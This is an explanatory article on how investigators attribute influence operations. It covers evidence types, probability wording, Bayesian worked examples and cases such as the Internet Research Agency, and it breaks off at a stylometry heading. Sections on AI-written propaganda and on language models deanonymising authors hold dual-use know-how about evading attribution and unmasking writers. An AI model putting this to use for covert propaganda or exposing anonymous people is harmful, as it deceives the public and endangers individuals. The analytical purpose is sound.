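# Attributing AI-enabled influence operations and the limits of technical attribution

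## What it means to attribute an influence operation

An influence operation is a deceptive, organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The people who run one may pose as local activists on social media, build websites that imitate newspapers, or pay strangers to hold rallies without telling them where the money comes from. Attribution means finding out who those people are and whom they work for. The result is a reasoned claim about who ran or ordered the operation, with a stated degree of confidence.

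Social media companies, research groups, journalists and intelligence agencies all attribute influence operations, and public attribution is recent. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter announced their first three removals of influence networks in late 2017. The large platforms announced more than 350 from 2018 to 2022, according to *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a study for two research centres that advise NATO and European governments. The study distinguishes blame, which anyone can assign without evidence, from attribution, a methodical process in which investigators collect evidence, assess it and approve it for release.

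### Detection, attribution and impact

Detection means finding that accounts or content are inauthentic, which an investigator can do without knowing who is responsible. Platforms often look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing.

In its fourth threat report, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation during 2025. It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although they showed signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks.

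Impact is a separate question from both. Analysts sometimes grade an operation's reach on the six-step Breakout Scale, which measures how far the operation spread beyond its own accounts, not who ran it. Pamment and Smith describe a Facebook group that an adversary created in 2018 to promote a demonstration. Hundreds of real people signed up before Facebook removed it. Knowing who created the group is not enough to judge its impact, because the people who joined had their own grievance.

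### Four levels of claim

"Russia did it" can mean several things, and each needs its own support. An attribution can reach four levels.

| Level | The claim | Evidence that can support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | These accounts or sites belong together | Shared registration details, reused text, synchronised posting | Who runs them |
| Operator | This person or team runs them | A real name behind a username, login data, a careless slip | Who employs them |
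| Organisation | This company, agency or unit employs them | Premises, staff lists, management records | On whose behalf it acts |
| Sponsor | This client orders, pays for or directs the work | Payments, contracts, private messages, testimony | Whether someone stands behind the client |

EEAS analysts use the term "information manipulation set" for the digital footprint of a persistent activity that they presume comes from one actor, who may be unknown. They warn readers not to confuse the footprint with the actor.

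A hacking case shows how much new evidence each further step in attribution can require. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike pursued an intruder who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping, which gave the researcher the operator's name but not his employer. He then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder labelled "office" held pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. He used these to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing, though they note that staff at two rival security companies were more sceptical about research into online personas.

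Investigators are most tempted to guess when they move from identifying the operator to identifying the sponsor. In a hypothetical from Rid and Buchanan, the Saudi government discovers that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Aramco. Officials might assume that Iran had tasked them, even if the evidence established only who the activists were.

Platforms routinely identify who ran an operation without being able to establish who it was for. In the database of takedowns that Pamment and Smith examined, public relations, marketing and communications companies accounted for about 21% of attributed operations, the largest single category. Governments accounted for 7%. Many of those companies probably worked for a government, party or private client, but a platform cannot confirm this from its own technical data. It needs outside evidence, such as financial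 trails or private communications. Public attributions tend to obscure the relationship with phrases like "Kremlin-backed" or "individuals associated with", which could mean employment, payment, instruction or sympathy.

### Kinds of evidence

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model, which shaped much of the later work in the field, divides the attribution of computer intrusions into layers. Technical analysts ask how an intrusion happened. Operational analysts combine those findings with other information to work out what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. At the strategic layer, senior analysts and officials ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at each higher layer, because forensic traces can establish how someone broke in, but inferring a motive requires judgement and a comparison of rival hypotheses.

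Attribution comes in degrees, and its quality depends on the range of sources an investigator can use, which intelligence officers call aperture. In the Moonlight Maze case of 1998, spies had broken into American defence and research networks. US investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. They could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding these other sources.

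Pamment and Smith adapted this thinking to influence operations. They sort the material into four types:

- Technical evidence covers the traces an operation leaves in digital systems, such as domain ownership, IP addresses and the data a platform records when someone opens an account.
- Behavioural evidence covers what the accounts do: when they post, what they share, whom they follow, how they amplify one another.
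- Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and the question of who benefits.
- Legal and ethical assessment identifies nobody. It governs whether an investigator should publish a name, and in what words.

Each of the four types of evidence can come from open sources, proprietary company data or classified intelligence, forming a grid of twelve cells. Few investigators have access to more than a handful of these cells. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024) builds on this grid, and Smith, Pamment and colleagues later applied it to real cases in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*. Presenting a newer version in 2025, Palmertz stressed that analysts should combine several kinds of evidence instead of relying on a single indicator.

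Generative AI affects two kinds of evidence differently. Linguistic evidence, which Pamment and Smith place under context, includes grammar mistakes, odd vocabulary and other signs of an author's native language. Insider evidence comes from within the operation and includes staff accounts, leaked files, payment records and intercepted messages. A language model changes how an operator's prose reads, but it doesn't change the operation's payment records.

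Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations. Analysis of political context and analysis of narratives each appeared in 83% of the reports, research into the accounts themselves in 59%, and linguistic analysis in 24%. These figures describe what the researchers published, which may differ from the evidence the attributions were based on. Of the 59 reports, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to an existing one, usually a platform's. The platforms rarely released the technical data behind their attributions.

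### What carries over from hacking cases

Many of the methods used to attribute hacking also work for influence operations, because hackers and propagandists both reuse infrastructure, work regular hours and make mistakes. In one US indictment of Chinese army officers, prosecutors described intruders whose systems went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching working hours in Shanghai. An analyst can look for the same pattern in a network of fake accounts. The results call for the same caution as in hacking cases, since Rid and Buchanan regard both working hours and language traces as easy to fake.

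The evidence differs, however. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's machines, such as malicious code, commands and connections to a controlling server, and forensic specialists can usually tell whether a break-in happened. A propaganda post may involve no intrusion, and the only technical traces of its origin may be held by the platform that hosted it. Posting an opinion is also generally legal, so investigators may have no crime that would give them the power to demand the platform's records.

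Authorship is also harder to isolate. Pamment and Smith observe that influence operations play out in public debate, where an invented story quickly mixes with posts from people who believe it. This makes it hard to distinguish the originator from the people who amplify and add to the story.

The difficulty of a hack is a clue to who did it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required rare engineering knowledge and probably a set of the same centrifuges to test it on. Hardly any government could have managed that, so the list of suspects was short. Influence operations mostly lack this clue, because anyone with an internet connection can write a divisive post. Analysts therefore fall back on asking who benefits, but an operator who wants to frame someone else can plan for that question.

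### Two cases from before generative AI

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online, including during the 2016 presidential election. In February 2018 a US grand jury charged thirteen Russians and three companies. The allegations in the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), cover every level in the table. It describes the false accounts and names people who ran them, including Irina Kaverzina and Vladimir Venkov, who each operated several American personas. It also gives the office address (55 Savushkina Street), the management hierarchy and the size of the unit aimed at the United States, which had more than eighty staff by July 2016.

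They also traced the agency's funding. By September 2016 the agency was submitting monthly budgets of more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million) to Concord, a company controlled by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Concord allegedly labelled its payments as software support and routed them through about fourteen bank accounts in the names of affiliates. In May 2016, days before Prigozhin's birthday, the agency's staff arranged for a real American to stand outside the White House with a sign reading "Happy 55th Birthday Dear Boss".

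Very little of this could have come from reading the posts. Their language could not reveal a monthly budget or the false description on a payment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, officials thanked Facebook, Twitter and PayPal for their help and quoted a message in which one defendant allegedly wrote of "covering tracks" after the FBI had "busted our activity". The officials alleged no effect on the election's outcome. Some of the evidence was neither secret nor compelled, however. *Matching Mueller's Explosive Indictment* (2018), by DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, found that much of the information was already in open sources, some of it since 2014.

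An indictment contains allegations that prosecutors must prove at trial. Prigozhin removed much of the doubt about his own role in February 2023, when he said that he had founded and financed the agency (Reuters, *Russia's Prigozhin admits links to what U.S. says was election-meddling troll farm*, 2023).

Attributing the operation to the Russian state is a further claim. In July 2019 the judge in the Concord case criticised officials for publicly tying the defendants to the Russian government, a link the indictment had not made, as The Washington Times (2019) reported. Kannan (2019), in *Government Violated D.C. Local Rule in Concord Management Case, Court Finds*, explains that the court restricted further public statements about the case. The ruling protected a defendant from prejudice and did not decide whether the Kremlin gave orders. Pamment and Smith think it likely that the agency acted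 on the state's behalf or under its instructions, but the state did not own the agency, which let President Putin disclaim it.

Secondary Infektion was an operation that planted stories and forgeries across the internet. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, mapped it in 2020 and traced more than 2,500 pieces of content across over 300 platforms, posted between January 2014 and early 2020, according to Euromaidan Press' *Secondary Infektion* (2020). Graphika said the actor came from Russia, but even with this much material it could not identify which organisation employed the operators.

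EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation, reported that the operators made basic vocabulary and grammar errors, misspelt names and used Russian terms in place of English ones, but it still called the operation impossible to attribute at the time. The errors are consistent with a Russian-speaking author but don't identify the author's employer, because every plausible employer in Russia hires Russian speakers. Graphika's researchers doubted that the operation belonged to the Internet Research Agency or to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, because its methods looked different from theirs, but they could not rule it out. "We have not ruled out that this could be a GRU operation," the company's Camille François said in *The Russian Disinfo Operation You Never Heard About* (2020), an article republished by Free Russia Forum.

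### How operations use generative models

In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would bring more actors into influence operations and make campaigns larger, content more persuasive and operations harder to discover. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika report, checked such expectations against documented cases. It found that the speed and scale of operations had increased, but the quality of their output had stayed low and few real people engaged with it.

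The operators of CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, use language models to plagiarise, translate and rewrite articles from real news outlets. They set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text. A network that Graphika named Falsos Amigos, very likely based in China, ran 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that republished material from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as AI-written summaries and translations. Its operators left CGTN's logo on some of the images. The source code of one site also contained an image URL that included text, apparently a prompt for generating a logo.

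Sneer Review, another of the cases, is harder to attribute to a sponsor. OpenAI exposed it in June 2025 as a likely Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and the comments beneath them. Graphika then saw accounts on X using the same tactic to push messages that were pro-China, anti-China, pro-Russian, or in favour of the Iranian opposition or India's ruling party. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy suspect a commercial contractor with several clients. If they are right, an analyst who asks who benefits from a given post could identify at most one customer, and could not identify any from the style.

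*Cheap Tricks* is limited by its sample, which contains only operations that somebody caught. An operator who used a model well, checked the output and left no stray prompts would be less likely to appear in it. The finding of low quality therefore applies to known operations, and may make investigators look more capable than they are. *Cheap Tricks* also considers leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claimed to use AI to profile users and tailor messages to them at scale, but it reports no compelling evidence of such a campaign in action.

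The EEAS count points to rapid adoption of AI. Its analysts found AI in 147 incidents in 2025, 27% of the total, up from 41 incidents the year before. Operators used it for synthetic voices, cloned speech, video, and text translated into many languages at once. The analysts also judged most of the material poor and its impact limited. They caution that their sample reflects what they chose to monitor, not all such activity. Any count of this kind may miss fluent machine-written text, so the true share could well be higher.

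### The argument that attribution fails

The worry about AI and attribution comes down to a short argument:

1. Attribution rests on linguistic and behavioural fingerprints, the recurring traits that link activity to a source.
2. Generative models remove those fingerprints.
3. Nothing replaces them.

So attribution fails.

The Internet Research Agency case casts some doubt on the premise that attribution rests on fingerprints, because the most specific findings there concerned salaries, bank accounts and meetings. The premise fits the other older case, Secondary Infektion, much better, since investigators linked that activity through distinctive habits and learned little more.

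The claim that models remove fingerprints is strongest for language. A Russian speaker with a good model can now avoid the mistakes that EUvsDisinfo listed. It is less clear whether the claim holds for behaviour. Software that runs accounts can vary its hours and phrasing, but somebody still has to register domains and pay for servers. The operators of CopyCop and Falsos Amigos also left traces that could not have existed without AI tools.

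Investigators may be able to replace the lost evidence with other sources, such as hidden marks in AI output, AI companies' records, payments and people willing to talk. Some of these sources have obvious gaps. For example, if an operator privately runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer has no record of that use to search.

"Attribution fails" is also ambiguous about which level fails. Even if models spoiled only the evidence that ties accounts together, attribution at every higher level could suffer. Proof of sponsorship mostly comes from other evidence, but investigators usually need a cluster of accounts before they know whose bank records to ask for. Rid and Buchanan note, however, that inquiries do not always begin with technical traces. Sometimes the first warning comes from an intelligence source or the political situation, and analysts work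 downwards from there.

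## How confidence in an attribution is built and stated

Investigators seldom prove who ran an influence operation. They usually publish a judgement qualified by a term such as "likely" or "high confidence", and readers have to work out how much doubt remains. "Likely" expresses the probability that the claim is true, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate.

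An analyst who knows only that three countries had a motive might give one of them a 40% chance of being responsible, but with low confidence, because a single new document could change the estimate drastically. Another analyst who has studied the case for months and found strong evidence pointing both ways might also say 40%, but with much more confidence.

### Words for probability

US intelligence agencies have written rules for expressing both. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, ties seven steps of probability to fixed words:

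| Either of these terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence can rest on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst would therefore write that actor A very likely ran the accounts, then state in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is moderate and explain why. Analysts should also assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, say what new information would change their minds.

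The rules for confidence are looser than the rules for probability. In a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University complained that the directive had never defined confidence levels. Most agencies used the same three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the most emphasis on the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. "High confidence" could mean different things in reports from different agencies.

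Probability and confidence are also not fully separable. The National Intelligence University researchers gave the example of an analyst who says that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but has low confidence in that judgement, a pairing they called nonsensical. An analyst needs strong evidence to get close to certainty, so weak evidence should pull the estimate back towards the middle of the probability scale.

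These rules bind only US intelligence agencies. A technology company or university that calls an attribution "likely" may not mean the 55–80% range, or any specific range.

### Comparing rival explanations

Before choosing any of these words, an analyst has to consider who else could have run the operation. A widely taught method for this is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer (1999) set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles first written for the CIA.

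The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, begins with a common mistake, in which analysts pick the explanation they find most plausible and look for evidence that supports it. They usually find plenty, and fail to notice that most of it fits other explanations too.

The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently, and then lists the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. The analyst then draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and judges, row by row, how well each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them has no diagnostic value, so the analyst removes it. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

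The analyst then works down the columns and tries to eliminate hypotheses. The analyst usually ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as most likely, even if its rivals have more evidence for them, because it is easy to list many facts consistent with any reasonable hypothesis. The analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two items that might be wrong, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future observations that would change the assessment.

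The method has a mixed record. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use it or work without it, on a task for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. This was one small experiment, but it is a reason not to treat a neat grid in a report as a sign that the conclusion is correct. The grid is more dependable for showing critics which items the conclusion rests on.

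Counting the marks against each hypothesis gives a slight mismatch the same weight as a near impossibility. Heuer regards the count as only a rough ranking and suggests refining it by estimating how probable each piece of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

### Putting numbers on the clues

Dividing one of those probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far such a ratio should move an investigator's opinion. In its odds form:

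**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

In symbols, where A means that actor A is responsible and E is the evidence:

P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | not A)]

The term P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is responsible.

Take an invented case. Investigators find a network of fake accounts and suspect actor A. They start with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, perhaps because A has run about a fifth of similar operations. They then find three clues:

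- **Language slips.** The posts contain mistakes that appear in half of A's operations and a tenth of everyone else's, so the likelihood ratio is 5.
- **Infrastructure.** The accounts link to websites on an unusual server set-up, which appears in 40% of A's operations and 2% of others. The ratio is 20.
- **Matching narratives.** The posts repeat A's political line, as do 80% of A's operations and 40% of others. The ratio is 2.

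If the clues are independent, the investigators can multiply all three ratios. To turn odds into a probability, they divide the first number by the sum of both, so odds of 50 to 1 become 50/51, or about 98%.

| Clues available | Calculation | Odds for A | Probability | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/4 × 5 × 20 × 2 | 50 to 1 | 98% | Almost certain |
| No language slips | 1/4 × 20 × 2 | 10 to 1 | 91% | Very likely |
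| No infrastructure | 1/4 × 5 × 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% | Likely |
| Narratives only | 1/4 × 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% | Unlikely |

Now suppose A's staff start using a language model and the slips disappear. If every suspect can use the same models, fluent prose is about as probable from A as from anyone else, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it neither helps nor hurts the case. Without the slips, the probability that A is responsible falls from 98% to 91%, and the chance of blaming the wrong party rises from 1 in 51 to 1 in 11. If the investigators also lose the infrastructure evidence, they have only the narratives and should think A is probably not responsible.

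How much AI weakens an attribution therefore depends on what other evidence investigators have. An attribution based mainly on language will fail, but good infrastructure evidence may limit the loss to one level on the confidence scale.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If A were one of a hundred equally plausible suspects, the odds would start at 1 to 99, and the same three clues would raise them only to about 2 to 1, or 67%. If investigators base their starting odds on past attributions, any mistakes in those attributions also affect the new one.

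Investigators rarely have the frequencies that this example assumes. Nobody has a complete record of A's operations, let alone everyone else's, so in practice the ratios are expert guesses. The arithmetic is still useful because an analyst who does it has to ask how often the same clue would appear if someone else were responsible.

A matching narrative is weak evidence because sincere supporters, hired contractors and opportunists chasing an audience may all push the same story. Even if every one of A's operations repeated A's political line, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 2.5, because 40% of other operations repeat it too.

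### When clues overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that if the investigator already knew whether A was responsible, finding one clue would not make another more or less likely. Otherwise the investigator counts the same information twice.

Suppose the infrastructure clue in the example consists of an IP address and a security certificate. An analyst who gives each a ratio of 20 would multiply the starting odds by 400 and reach 100 to 1, or 99%. But if both come from the same server, and anyone using that server would have both, the second adds no evidence. The correct odds are then 5 to 1, or 83%, and the chance of error is about one in six instead of one in a hundred.

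Clues can also overlap in less obvious ways. An unrelated website that copies articles from A's state media will reproduce both A's political line and the translators' grammar mistakes, so those two clues can appear together without A's involvement. Someone trying to frame A would also plant several matching clues at once. The analyst therefore has to calculate each new clue's ratio assuming the earlier clues are already known. The second clue's ratio becomes P(E₂ | A, E₁) / P(E₂ | not A, E₁), which may be much closer to 1 than the clue's ratio on its own.

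Agreement between reports may add little confidence in an attribution, because many reports only cite someone else's. Five reports that repeat one platform's finding provide little more evidence than that finding alone.

### Likely Chinese, institution unknown

Published attributions almost never include likelihood ratios, but readers can still ask how well each clue distinguishes between suspects. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their users generated short comments and political cartoons attacking American technology policy and tariffs, and accounts that were likely inauthentic then posted this material on X.

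The company concluded that the accounts likely originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They repeatedly used terms typical of China's public security system, asking for risk assessments about protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. One described the social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese expression for accounts that flood a platform with comments, and asked for content that would benefit China.

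These clues differ in strength. Simplified Chinese suggests only that the user writes it, and many people who do live outside China. A VPN is consistent with a user in China, but also with anyone else who wants to hide their location. The requests about Shanghai crowds and petitioners are stronger evidence, because few people outside Chinese public security work would need such assessments. Most of this evidence was in the prompts, and none of it was visible to readers of the finished English comments.

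OpenAI said only that the accounts were likely supporting activities aligned with the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. It did not say that the party ordered those activities, or claim to know which institution the users belonged to. Police officers, a contractor working for the police or staff at a local government office could all plausibly have written such prompts.

OpenAI also had to decide whether other activity belonged to the same operation. A second set of X accounts had been spreading false claims that their ChatGPT data had been stolen. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly amplified accounts in the first group. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI checked everyone else who had quoted it and found that they all looked inauthentic too. This made the shared quote much stronger evidence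 of a link, because it suggested that ordinary users were not quoting the post. OpenAI judged that the two groups were likely part of the same network.

OpenAI said a second overlap was insufficient to establish a connection conclusively. An X account that had posted one of the cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line", had shared. Anyone can copy a public image, so two separate operators with similar politics might easily post the same one.

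The wording is careful, but outsiders have only OpenAI's summary of the prompts and cannot check how typical the quoted terms were. OpenAI was also a target of the stolen-data claims, so it was investigating an attack on its own reputation. It gives no percentage for "likely".

### Ranking sponsors from the outside

In *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, investigated PRISONBREAK, their name for a network of more than fifty fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. They had no access to the operators' private data, but they had an unusually good clue to the sponsor.

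On 23 June 2025, during a twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. Human Rights Watch put the strikes between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05, apparently during the strikes, an account in the PRISONBREAK network posted an AI-generated video that purported to show the explosion at the prison gate. Several international news outlets republished it as real. Other accounts in the network soon told residents that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners.

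Fittarelli and colleagues had high confidence that the accounts were inauthentic and coordinated. The operators had created them in 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. About half the accounts used the same obscure email domain, and most of the posts came through X's desktop site during Middle Eastern working hours. None of this identifies a sponsor, so the researchers used analysis of competing hypotheses to compare ten items of evidence with three possible sponsors: Israel, the United States and some other government.

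| Possible sponsor | Items that fit | Items that could go either way | Items that do not fit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, directly or through a contractor | 10 | 0 | 0 | High likelihood |
| United States | 3 | 6 | 1 | Medium-high likelihood |
| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 | Low likelihood |

The grid looks more decisive than it is. Two of the ten items, skilled use of AI and consistent use of Persian, fit all three sponsors, so the researchers should have removed them under Heuer's rules. Two others, advance knowledge of Israeli strikes and posts synchronised with those strikes, are largely the same evidence, since the researchers inferred the knowledge from the posts' timing.

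Only the network's resemblance to other campaigns that investigators had attributed to Israel counts outright against American responsibility, and it would lose its force if those attributions were wrong. In their written explanation, Fittarelli and colleagues describe three more items, including the working hours, as inconsistent with American responsibility, but in the grid they mark all three as items that could count for or against it.

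The grid also treats the Israeli foreign minister's reposting of the fake video, and failure to retract it, as evidence against other governments having made it. But the video had fooled news organisations, and a minister whose country had just bombed the prison might well have shared it no matter who made it.

The timing is much stronger evidence. Few people outside the Israeli government would have known about the strike in advance. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional team could conceivably have made the material without warning, but consider this less likely. Such a team would have had at most 48 minutes between the first explosion and the video. As video generators become faster, a gap that short will become weaker evidence of advance knowledge.

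The ratings are also limited to three hypotheses about governments, so the grid has no column for an Iranian exile group or a private company acting on its own. Unless two governments worked together, at most one of the three hypotheses can be more than 50% likely, so "high" and "medium-high" make more sense as grades of how well each explanation fits the evidence than as probabilities.

The researchers called Israeli involvement the most likely explanation but said they could not attribute the operation conclusively. They wanted account data for a conclusive attribution, but X does not share that data with outside researchers. They sent X a list of the accounts two days before publication and had received no reply by the time the report came out.

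### How often attributions are right

An investigator can follow all these steps and still be wrong, and may never find out. Confirmation comes only when someone leaks documents, confesses or produces records in court. Prigozhin's admission about the Internet Research Agency came five years after the US indictment, and most operators never admit their role. Error rates for attributions of influence operations are therefore largely unknown.

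Confirmed cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Prosecutors tend to bring charges when they have good evidence, and leaks expose organisations with careless security or unhappy staff. Even if investigators were right in nearly all of these cases, they could be wrong much more often in harder ones.

It is hard to judge an analyst from a single result, because someone who gives a claim a 90% chance and turns out to be wrong may have been unlucky. To test whether claims given a 90% chance are true about 90% of the time, researchers need many such claims with known answers.

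Researchers have compared stated confidence with outcomes for forecasts, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) summarises three earlier studies. Canadian intelligence analysts were not confident enough across 1,514 forecasts. A set of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation showed too much confidence at first and later improvement. A study of 99 American forecasts found too much confidence on some subjects and too little on others.

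*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports new research on 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who made 63,130 judgements about the probability that statements on international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Almost all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Two minutes of training reduced this overconfidence significantly.

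These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, so the 57% figure should not be applied to a months-long investigation. But they are a reason to be wary of first impressions, and an attribution usually begins with one. The officials were especially likely to believe false statements, and in an attribution that error would mean accusing the wrong party.

Simulations offer another way to test attribution when the real culprits are unknown, because the researcher knows who did what. *ARCANE* (2026) tested a Bayesian system for recognising the same hackers across separate campaigns. Over 18 simulated months, its average confidence stayed at about 0.15 to 0.20, far below the 0.85 that the researchers required for a high-confidence attribution, because the skilled attackers looked too similar in the features the system could observe. The result comes from simulated intrusions, not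 influence operations, but the same problem would arise if several operators used the same models to write their posts. Collecting more posts would then help little, because any of the operators could have produced them.

Practitioners may also have little reason to check old attributions. For *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 security professionals who investigate sophisticated hacking groups. The interviewees generally cared more about what an attacker was likely to do next than about which country was behind an attack, since they could usually respond without knowing. Saha and colleagues also found that the lack of standard names for hacking groups made it harder to combine information from different sources. When two companies use different names, an outsider may struggle to tell whether they agree.

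## What language can still reveal about an author

Investigators can use language in three ways. They can compare an anonymous text with a known person's writing, which may identify an operator. They can look for mistakes that come from the writer's native language, which at best narrows the search to speakers of that language. Or they can look for signs that several posts share a source, which supports a claim about a cluster even if nobody knows who wrote them. Language models weaken some of these methods much more than others.

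### How stylometry works

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies on habits that writers rarely notice. Everyone who writes English needs function words such as "of", "but" and "which", whatever the subject, yet people use them at different rates. Programs also count short sequences of characters, including punctuation, across the whole text. The word "which", for example, contains "whi", "hic" and "ich". These counts reflect spelling, word endings and punctuation habits. The program gives more weight to sequences that are rare in other texts and learns which patterns separate one author from another.

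Many researchers now use learned embeddings instead of choosing features by hand. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Researchers train the network so that texts by the same author get similar numbers. They average the embeddings of each author's known texts into a profile, then assign an anonymous text to the author whose profile is closest to the text's embedding.

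*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes another approach, in which a language model first paraphrases the anonymous text into a neutral style. The researchers then show the model a sample of a suspect's writing and measure how much probability it assigns to the original wording. If the sample makes the original wording easier to predict, the two texts probably share a style.

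Any of these methods can confuse style with subject, since a reporter who always covers oil prices is easy to recognise by the word "barrel". Malik and Awan (2026) checked for this in *The Assistant Erased You* by shuffling the words in their test texts. The accuracy of LUAR, an embedding model built to identify authors, fell from 71% to 20.5%, so LUAR had depended heavily on word order. The accuracy of a general-purpose embedding model fell only from 38.5% to 36%, which suggests that it had mostly been matching topics.

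### Short posts and long lists of suspects

Stylometry combines many clues, such as how often a writer uses a particular word, but each is weak in a short text. Suppose a writer uses "however" five times per thousand words and most people use it twice. In 10,000 words, an analyst would expect about 50 uses from this writer and 20 from most others. In a 40-word post, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.08, so the word will probably be absent whoever wrote it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models change personal stories, avoided a traditional word-frequency method because its texts averaged 244 words, and the method suits such short texts poorly. Many social media posts are far shorter.

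More samples of an author's known writing make attribution easier. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an AI agent that combined stylometric measurements with a language model's judgement. The agent had to pick out one journalist's work from a set of news articles, half of them by other people. With 10 known articles by the journalist, it scored 0.674 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. With 500 it scored 0.827, though the gains levelled off at around 300. The score fell to 0.595 when the agent had to tell three target journalists apart, and to 0.363 with ten.

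A long list of suspects also produces false matches. A test that wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand will probably match nobody by mistake among 20 suspects, but among 89,000 people it will produce about 89 false matches, and the real author may not be on the list. Most experiments use a short list that is certain to include the author, but investigators of influence operations often have no list, or no writing samples from the people on it. When Zhang and Zhang's agent had to compile its own list of 20 candidates from web searches and its built-in knowledge, the list included the true author only 1.2% of the time.

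The newest language models can sometimes name an author without a list of candidates. Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised her from unpublished text, including some from her schooldays. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150-word snippets were enough, but Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude knows who you are*, describes a less prominent writer whom the model recognised from a long passage but not from much shorter versions of it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested this ability more systematically and found that leading models could name many authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates.

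This could expose a journalist or copywriter who takes work from an influence operation, because a model may have seen their published articles. It is less of a threat to an office worker who runs fake accounts and has never published anything under their own name.

### After a model has rewritten the text

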